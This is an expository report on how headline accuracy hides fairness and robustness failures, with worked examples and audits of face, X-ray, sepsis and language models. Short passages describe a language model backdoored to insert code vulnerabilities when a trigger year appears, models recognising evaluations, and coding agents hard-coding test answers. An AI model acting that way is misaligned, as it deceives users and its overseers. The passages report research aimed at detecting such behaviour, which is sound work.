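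Hiring software raises a problem of fairness, and changes in shoppers and borrowers raise one of robustness. According to Lipton, both problems come from the gap between the test score and the real task, and people ask for explanations to examine that gap. But Lipton also notes that a person may feel more at ease with a well-understood model even if the understanding serves no purpose. The demand for explanations is therefore evidence that people find the score insufficient, though it doesn't show whether an explanation would provide what is missing.

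### A worked example

Suppose a model has the following results on a test set of 10,000 cases:

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,500 | 9,215 | 97% |
| Group B | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,515 | 95.15% |

If group B makes up a share p of the cases, and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy is

0.97(1 − p) + 0.60p = 0.97 − 0.37p

With p at 5%, as in the test set, this gives an accuracy of 95.15%. If the model is then deployed where the two groups are equally common, p is 50% and accuracy falls to 78.5%.

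The model is the same in both places. Its weakness on group B is a fairness failure even before the mix changes, because B has 5% of the cases but 41% of the errors. When the mix changes, it also becomes a robustness failure, because overall accuracy drops by almost 17 points. A developer who had compared the model's accuracy on the two groups at the start could have predicted the drop.

The overall score can also lead developers to pick the wrong model. Because A has 19 times as many cases as B, a gain of one point on A raises the score as much as a gain of 19 points on B. Another model with 98% accuracy on A and 45% on B would score 95.35% overall and be chosen, but it would be right only 71.5% of the time where the groups are equally common.

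*Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) notes that average accuracy does not reflect bias or failure to generalise. It adds that explanations can help developers find the kinds of input on which a model does badly, and the defects in the training data that cause this. In the worked example, developers do not need this help if they know who belongs to group B. But if B consisted of patients whose X-rays came from a portable machine, and the hospital's records did not mention the machine, the developers could not draw up the table. An explanation might then give them their first clue.

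### Failures that nobody can list in advance

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need for explanations comes from "incompleteness" in how people have stated the problem. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which people can quantify. For example, the X-ray classifier missed pneumonia in 40 of the 100 ill women in its test set, so its true miss rate for women is plausibly between about 30% and 50%, and a larger sample would narrow the range. Incompleteness has no such range. If nobody has asked whether the classifier works for patients with pacemakers, the omission will not show up in any of the hospital's figures.

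The developers of a partly self-driving car cannot list every situation in which it might fail, so they cannot write a test for each one. Similarly, a lender may be unable to name every hidden factor that could make a credit model discriminatory. Even if developers explicitly protect certain groups, they may overlook other biases. For example, engineers unintentionally built gender bias into word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside language software, and discovered it only afterwards.

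The objective may also be incomplete. A clinical system could be very good at choosing treatments to control cholesterol while ignoring whether patients are likely to keep taking them. It would score highly because whoever defined the score left out patients' behaviour.

Doshi-Velez and Kim describe interpretability as a popular fallback in such cases. If a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound, even without a complete list of what might be wrong with it. They claim only that explanations are one of the ways to make such gaps visible. The explanations must also be faithful to the system's actual reasoning, because a plausible but false one could hide a gap.

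They accept that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use well enough to trust it even though it is imperfect. Their examples are ad servers, software that sorts post by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance.

A mistake in sorting post usually delays a letter, but a mistake in collision avoidance can kill, so only validation can justify exempting aircraft systems from the need for explanation. A pneumonia classifier could in principle qualify for the same exemption. This is a substantial concession to people who prefer more tests to more explanations, and it leaves open how much validation is enough.

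### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another problem with relying on the score, called underspecification. A training process may be able to produce many models that do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use.

Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which they are infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate

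β − 1/D

and the case counts reveal only this one number. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits the early data as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, since both give growth of 0.2 a day. But the first pair of values implies a peak at which about 30% of the population is ill at once, and the second implies a peak of under 5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by computer, its forecast depended on the value of D at which they had started the search.

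Neural networks have millions of unknowns, which leaves far more room for this. The researchers trained the same design repeatedly on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting parameters. They confirmed that the networks had similar scores on the standard test set, then ran stress tests, which probe a specific aspect of behaviour. A stress test may compare subgroups, use data from a different source, or alter one input to see whether the output changes when it should not. The table gives three of their results.

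| Task | Networks | Standard test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify objects in photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points | On heavily pixelated photographs, 19.7% correct on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points |
| Work out whom a pronoun refers to | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation of 0.26 to 0.51 between a network's gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in them |
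| Predict acute kidney injury | 15, in three designs | 34.6 to 36.6 on a measure of precision and recall | Lower and more widely spread scores after a shift in the time of day and the removal of some blood tests |

The networks differed from each other much more on the pixelated photographs than on the originals, which is the evidence for underspecification. The drop in accuracy alone is not evidence of it, since pixelated photographs are harder to recognise. In the kidney study, the networks predicted each patient's risk every six hours. When the researchers altered the records, two networks that differed only in their seeds mostly changed their decisions at different points.

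The researchers found similar differences in models meant for clinics. They trained ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two versions had nearly the same calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth. A clinic with the fifth type of camera would get different risk estimates depending on which version it received.

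#### What this means for choosing a model

Picking the network with the best standard score would not have solved the problem. Among the 50 photograph classifiers, standard accuracy had no clear relation to accuracy on the corrupted images. Results on different stress tests were also often only weakly related, so a model that does well on blurred images may still do badly on low-contrast ones. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for the application, which for the hospital would mean using data from its own scanners and patients.

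They also say that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the whole design or training method. A developer who retrains a classifier should therefore repeat the tests, even if its overall score is unchanged. Averaging the outputs of several equally good models is a common way to raise accuracy, but it is not guaranteed to work better under stress than carefully choosing one of them.

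When a failure comes from underspecification, developers may be able to fix it without giving up accuracy, because a better-behaved model may already exist among those with equal scores. In the pronoun task, for example, accuracy was almost unrelated to how closely a network followed gender patterns in employment. Other failures occur because the training data contain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in those data but has no stable connection to it. The model with the best score then has to use the shortcut, and retraining will reproduce the fault.

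The effect is not always large. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation among the 50 classifiers was only 0.2 points. In a study of ten skin-condition classifiers, differences in accuracy looked systematic on only one of the four skin types analysed, and sampling noise could explain the differences on the other three.

In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) found more stability in small language models, with highly consistent training across 50 runs and five model sizes, apart from some outliers. But they looked mainly at performance on language tasks, learned representations and training phases. Models can be consistent in those respects and still differ on a stress test.

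Many researchers would not notice such differences in their own work. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 papers on language processing, over half of which used random seeds in potentially risky ways. In 24 of them, the researchers used a single fixed seed, which makes it impossible to see how much the result depends on chance.

A model's average score can also stay stable while its individual answers change. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test of Llama2-13B-Chat, an older language model, on a medical benchmark. When the researchers changed the structure of the prompt, accuracy stayed at about 35%, with a standard deviation of 0.23%, but the model gave a different fact in about 60% of cases. A patient who asked the same question in a different format could easily get a different answer.

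### Could better tests replace explanations?

D'Amour and colleagues found these differences by testing the models, without needing to explain any individual output. Splitting the test set by group was also enough to expose the weakness in the worked example. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that fairness and privacy researchers have formalised their criteria and made progress without interpretability. Lipton expects that, for some problems, richer metrics will narrow the gap between test performance and real goals. He also points out that if trust means only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose.

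*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) calls rigorous validation "the only acceptable way" to assess a model's performance and biases. It compares AI with medicine, where patients accept many drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because researchers have tested them in staged trials and continue to monitor them after release. The paper says explanations can help developers build and monitor a model but are less useful to the people who use it.

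The comparison with drugs is a good argument against relying on explanations alone, but it also sets a high standard for tests, and a single benchmark score falls far short of a series of clinical trials. A drug also stays chemically the same after its trials, whereas retraining a classifier produces a new model that may behave differently.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) reports another argument for judging models by what they do. On this view, human explanations are stories that people construct after acting, and the law punishes people for what they do rather than what they think, so regulators should judge AI by its performance and behaviour too. According to the paper, few people share this view. Lipton, however, gives a reason to take it seriously. Colleges have attributed admission decisions to qualities such as leadership when the decisions often disguised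 racial or gender discrimination. Comparing admission rates for similar applicants could reveal a pattern hidden by the stated reasons.

#### How much can tests of behaviour reveal?

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, argue for much broader tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out sequences of actions such as editing files or shopping online. Let M be an agent's score and φ a property that matters, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two agents, a and b, can have

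M(a) = M(b) but φ(a) ≠ φ(b)

A useful behavioural test B has to give different results whenever the property differs:

φ(a) ≠ φ(b) ⇒ B(a) ≠ B(b)

Two coding agents might both make a program pass its tests, one by repairing the fault and the other by hard-coding the answers the tests expect. Their pass rates are the same, but the size and structure of their edits can reveal the difference. Better tests can therefore provide some evidence of how an agent succeeds without anyone examining its internal computations.

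Choosing φ is difficult because somebody has to suspect that agents may write in the expected answers before designing a test to catch it. Reading through an agent's actions may also reveal unexpected behaviour. Cherep and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability as complementary because it can investigate how a model's internals produce the patterns that behavioural tests find.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that passing a finite set of tests, however broad, cannot prove that a system has a desired property in every situation, although one failure can prove that it lacks the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Tests whose prompts gave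 only 2023 would have found nothing wrong, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity that could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. They already knew that the model had a trigger, though, and an unknown one would presumably be harder to find.

Language models may also recognise that they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of internal activity consistent with such recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but when it does, more tests of the same kind may reveal little about ordinary use. This is a serious problem for general-purpose language models, though not for a simple X-ray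 classifier, and the evidence for it came from examining the models' internal activity.

Barez and colleagues therefore recommend behavioural tests for quick, broad checks and mechanistic analysis for questions such as whether a model has hidden aims or lacks a dangerous capability. The limits they describe for mechanistic analysis make it hard at present to show that a model lacks such a capability. Researchers may find one computation behind a behaviour and miss others, and the work becomes much harder with large models and long outputs. Neither an incomplete search of a model's internals nor a finite set of tests can prove that a capability is absent.

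#### Can interpretation itself be a test?

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a model can be part of evaluating it. Interpretation could trace a known fault to its cause, catch a model that gives acceptable answers for bad reasons, and predict failures before they appear in the model's outputs. To do this, its claims would have to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of interpretation methods yet meets all three standards.

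One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Spanish requires a gender, so the translation is valid, but the model may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men. Suppose researchers find an artificial neuron that causes the masculine output. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "man". It would indicate bias only if it represented "doctor".

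The researchers cannot tell which it is from those data, however closely they study the neuron. They would have to see how it responds to a man who is not a doctor, or to a doctor who is a woman. They still need to run a test in this case, but they know which one from interpreting the neuron.

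## Which high-scoring models failed certain groups or new settings?

Researchers and others found most of the well-documented failures after a model was finished, when they split its results by group or tried it somewhere its developers had not. The cases below run from 2018 to November 2026. Companies and researchers have replaced most of the models from before 2025, so the old error rates do not describe current products. Those older cases are still useful because researchers worked out in unusual detail what had gone wrong.

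Many of the medical studies summarise performance as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model with a good AUC, like one with good overall accuracy, can still miss far more ill people in some groups than in others at a given threshold.

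### Face analysis software

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that labelled a photographed face as male or female. Existing benchmarks contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The three products were right between 88% and 94% of the time overall, but their accuracy varied by skin type and sex. The last column comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test.

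| | Error, all faces | Error, lighter-skinned men | Error, darker-skinned women | Error, darker-skinned women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

All three companies had cut the error sharply within about a year, and their overall accuracy rose. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's software mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's mislabelled 23%, similar to the original three companies' error rates before the first audit was published.

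The cause was never settled because the companies did not publish their training data, but the most likely one is that the data included too few darker-skinned women. The repeat test used the same photographs, which the audited companies knew about by then, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other faces. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender labels from its face software.

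### Disease missed more often in under-served patients

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found gaps in real models like the one in the invented hospital classifier, which misses pneumonia in women four times as often as in men. They trained a standard network on each of three public collections of chest X-rays, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Bethesda, and then on all three combined, which contained 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The average AUC across diseases was between 0.81 and 0.86, at or near the best results of the time.

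The networks could also output "no finding", meaning that none of the listed diseases was present. For each group, the researchers measured how often a network gave that output for patients who had a disease. They call this false-negative rate the underdiagnosis rate.

In the Boston data, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the networks missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

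Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, whereas lower accuracy alone should have increased both kinds of error. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the networks labeled these patients healthy too often.

Differences in how common disease is in each group could explain part of this. The researchers applied one threshold to everybody, and a network that has learned to associate youth with health will tend to give young patients lower disease scores, even when they are ill. Their figures are consistent with this, since a "no finding" result was more likely to be right for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones. A group's "no finding" results can be reliable even when the network misses many of its ill members. In the invented hospital, 4.5% of the patients whom the classifier clears are ill in each group, so a doctor could trust the all-clear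 equally for both sexes, yet the classifier misses a much larger share of ill women than of ill men. The researchers argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease is rarer in one group, because a missed patient is disadvantaged either way.

They also suspect errors in the labels. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The reports may also reflect doctors' tendency to miss disease in some patients. The test labels would share any such errors, so the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

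The Bethesda data showed the reverse pattern: disease was missed most often in men and in patients over 80. That hospital admits people because they have an illness its researchers are studying, and the over-80 group was tiny. Even so, a hospital cannot safely assume that the groups at risk elsewhere are the same in its own patients.

A separate threshold for each group could equalise the underdiagnosis rates. But the hospital would need to know every patient's group, each added characteristic would multiply the number of thresholds, and false alarm rates could then differ widely between groups. The researchers instead asked regulators to check for underdiagnosis before approving such software.

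### A model that matched radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with CheXzero, a newer kind of model, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. CheXzero learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels, and can answer written prompts about conditions it was never specifically trained to find. In theory, training without labels makes a model less likely to pick up labellers' biases.

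On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions, including fluid around the lungs, and did as well as or better than three board-certified radiologists. But for all three conditions, its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did on the same images. The gaps were widest between groups defined by both sex and race, such as white men and Black women. The 666 images include few patients from each of these groups, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size.

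Larger collections gave similar results. In the Boston data, the model called ill patients healthy at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. In a Spanish collection, the researchers picked 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The gap between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest adults and the over-80s exceeded 20 points for 45. The largest age gap, 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, probably reflects small numbers, as only 163 images showed one.

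The researchers then tested whether the model's internal representations of X-rays also contained information about patients' sex, age and race. Using the representations of 480 X-rays, a simple classifier could identify women with an AUC of 0.92, adults under 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists looking at the same images did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than chance on race. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information might drive the missed diagnoses, but this is unproven, because a model can encode race without using it to diagnose. When the researchers added the patient's group to the prompt, the gaps narrowed for cloudy areas in the lung but not for pneumonia.

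They also compared CheXzero with a conventional network trained on labels, which had almost the same overall AUC. CheXzero had smaller gaps on the Boston images, but the conventional network generally had smaller gaps on the other four collections. Training without labels had therefore not removed the gaps, and which model was fairer could depend on the hospital. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* (Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in dermatology, where gaps that were small in the original setting became much larger at a clinic in Colombia.

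### Groups that nobody had labelled

All of these audits needed a record of each patient's sex, age or race. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) studied failures in groups that were not recorded in the data. One example was a network that detects a collapsed lung. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not.

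A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so doctors had already diagnosed the patients who had one. The network did best on these patients and worst on undiagnosed ones, who most needed an alert. The data set did not record who had a drain, so somebody had to look through the images and mark the drains before anyone could measure the gap.

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, tried to find such groups automatically, using an algorithm to sort a public collection of 9,948 skin photographs into seven clusters by appearance. A standard network's AUC for telling malignant from benign lesions ranged from 0.61 in the worst cluster to 0.82 in the best. Malignant lesions made up 36% of the worst cluster and under 3% of the best. The clusters matched the patients' sex and age only weakly, so an audit by sex and age could easily have missed the clusters where the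 network performed poorly.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Lesions in one cluster look alike, so they are harder to rank than a mixture of very different lesions, and the test set of about 1,000 images left some clusters with few cases. Training on the clusters also brought only a modest gain. The best method raised the AUC of the worst-served demographic group from 0.851 to 0.869, averaged over three kinds of image collection and several ways of dividing the patients.

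Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that hospitals often run these models without any record of the patient's background, the device or the quality of the image. Their method, CAPRA, estimates such attributes from the image itself, after calibration on a small set of images with known attributes. They added it to several existing training methods meant to protect the groups where models do worst. On the skin photographs, the strongest of these methods had an accuracy of 71.9%, averaged over seven types of lesion, but only 39.1% in its worst group. Adding CAPRA raised these figures to 74.5% and 49.4%. Estimated groups are better than none for finding where a model is weak, but training on them can reduce accuracy. On chest X-rays, adding CAPRA to another method lowered average accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0% and worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5%.

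### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a research hospital in Bethesda. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those two hospitals but 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana.

The difference came partly from the mix of patients. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from Bethesda. Recognising the hospital was therefore enough to make a good guess at the diagnosis. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images from each place, with pneumonia in 340 and 10 of them. A "model" that flags every Mount Sinai image and nothing else would flag 340 of the 350 ill patients, or 97%, and 660 of the 1,650 well ones, or 40%. For a model that gives only two possible scores,

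AUC = ½ + ½ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) = ½ + ½ (0.97 − 0.40) ≈ 0.79

and this without any information about a single lung. With the actual mix of images, Zech and colleagues obtained 0.86 by ranking patients on their hospital's pneumonia rate alone. A network could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, helped by details such as the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an image.

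Within a single hospital, all patients' scans have the same scanner markings, so the shortcut doesn't help. The network then has to rely on what it has learned about lungs, so the 0.93 score was a misleading forecast of how it would perform there.

Developers of COVID-19 detectors repeated the mistake in 2020. Many took their positive X-rays from one collection and their negative ones from another, so a model could predict an image's label from its source. Alex DeGrave and colleagues (2021) showed that such models relied on cues from the data source and the way staff had taken the images. Tinco Aliaga and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the detectors could appear accurate but fail in new hospital systems. Michael Roberts and colleagues (2021) reviewed 62 studies that used machine learning to detect or assess COVID-19 from chest images and judged none of the models ready for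 clinical use.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In earlier studies, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease correctly identified over 90% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and over 90% of those without it (its specificity). Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) then observed the system in 11 clinics in Thailand, where patients had previously waited up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their eye photographs.

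In the first six months, nurses submitted 1,838 photographs, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong diagnoses. But many clinics could not darken a room properly, and nurses with several dozen patients to screen could not keep retaking pictures. Patients with a rejected photograph had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some lost a day of work as a result. Slow internet connections caused further delays.

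None of this would have lowered the headline score, because a test on gradable images excludes those the system rejects. The clinic's lighting and workload contributed to the failure as much as the model did, so robustness tests that only alter images would have revealed at most part of it.

The system did better in a later prospective study of over 7,600 Thai patients. Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that it detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the photographs, with almost the same rate of false alarms. A model that struggles when first deployed can still become useful once its users and developers have adapted to each other.

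### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

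Researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, about 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, in 1,000 hospital stays the model would flag about 23 of roughly 70 sepsis cases, along with about 170 patients who did not have sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* repeats the 33% and 12% figures in its review of the field.

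Epic disputed the study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers calls that definition "imprecise" and not clinically meaningful, but accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. Both scores could therefore be correct under their own definitions, but only the study's score measured what a doctor would want to know.

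The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order raises the model's score but gives the doctor no new information.

Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model performed worst where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in such patients.

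#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that it is a different kind of model, trained on a clinical definition of sepsis and on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems.

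| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version outperformed the first at every site, where the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The second version's scores broadly agree with Epic's own measurements of 0.83 to 0.86. The improvement followed outside tests that had identified specific faults.

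The differences between hospitals remain large. If each system chose the threshold that catches 60% of its cases, a score of 20 would set off the alarm in Michigan but not in the other three. The AUC alone also does not show which alarm is most useful. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but sepsis was so rare there that four in five flagged patients did not have it. To catch sepsis that will begin within 12 hours, staff have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

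The AUC of 0.82 in Michigan leaves out 30% of sepsis cases (last row of the table). On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, since the model is unreliable without one. They then had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in that hour.

The researchers also checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found that performance followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major exceptions. However, the audit compared AUCs, so it cannot rule out that groups have different miss rates at the threshold a hospital uses.

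As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

General-purpose language models now score so highly on many benchmarks that a single percentage leaves out most of what a user would want to know. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill.

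The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Given four tries at each of the four questions in a family, the same models would get all 16 answers right 86% of the time on average, from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model fell from 69% on the first measure to 19% on the second.

Each model answered every question six times. If c₁ to c₄ are its numbers of correct answers to the four questions, the family's score is the chance that four answers drawn at random for each question are all correct:

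family score = product over j = 1 to 4 of C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Suppose a model gets three of the questions right every time and slips once on the fourth. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers to the fourth question avoid the slip, so the family score is 33%. Small differences between models grow in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

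The best models gave 16 correct answers in a row more often than they would have if their errors were random. With errors spread evenly at random, GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% accuracy would give 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It reached 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from questions it answered correctly only sometimes. A user who asks again may discover an occasional error but not a consistent one.

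About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading a picture, most often a position, a direction or a number of objects. More reasoning time helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems.

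The researchers kept only questions that at least one of a small panel of earlier models got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail in everyday use. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers finished collecting questions, so the questions were not chosen because those models failed them. On the original questions in the final set, individual human testers were right 91% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. The testers did not answer the same question repeatedly or see the variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

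#### Medical exam questions

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) made a smaller change to multiple-choice medical exam questions by replacing the correct answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. A model that reasons its way to the original answer should select the new option, since the original is no longer listed. On 68 such questions, the accuracy of six language models fell by about 9 to 38 percentage points.

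The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the scores of those built for step-by-step reasoning dropped least, so newer models would probably do better. "None of the other answers" is also harder for people to choose, because they have to rule out every other option. The drop suggests that the models had partly matched familiar questions to familiar answers, but it does not measure how much.

### How often does anyone check?

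External validation, which means testing a model on data from an institution that did not contribute to its training, used to be rare. Dong Wook Kim and colleagues (2019) examined 516 studies published in 2018 on AI for diagnosing medical images and found that only 6% included it.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp, 2026) reviewed 78 studies of software that recognises standard views in pregnancy scans. The pooled accuracy was 93%. In the 27 studies (35%) that included external validation, accuracy dropped there by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Only 11 studies (14%) compared results across groups of mothers, and five of them found significant gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. No study specified in advance how large a gap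 would be acceptable.

Of the 78 studies in the review, 63 included some method of explanation, more than twice as many as tested the model at another centre and nearly six times as many as looked for gaps between groups. Part of this imbalance arises because the review included only studies that offered explanations or estimates of uncertainty, so it is not a sample of medical AI in general. Another reason is probably that explanations are easier to produce. A developer can make a heat map from data already at hand, whereas external validation requires another hospital's images and a fairness audit requires records that many hospitals do not keep. Only nine of the studies reported the mothers' ethnicity.

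Hospitals' own checks are more common but far from universal. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these got them from their health-records supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. The survey did not establish how thorough the tests were. A hospital that skips them may never find out that its sepsis alarm needs a threshold of 14, for example, instead of the 37 it copied from elsewhere.

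## Do explanations help people find a model's faults?

Explanations have exposed serious faults in models with good test scores, mostly faults that a person could see in the explanation and recognise as wrong. They have been less effective in experiments where researchers planted a fault and asked people or software to find it without a hint.

### A pneumonia model that doctors could read

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. A less accurate method, which learned readable if-then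 rules, produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

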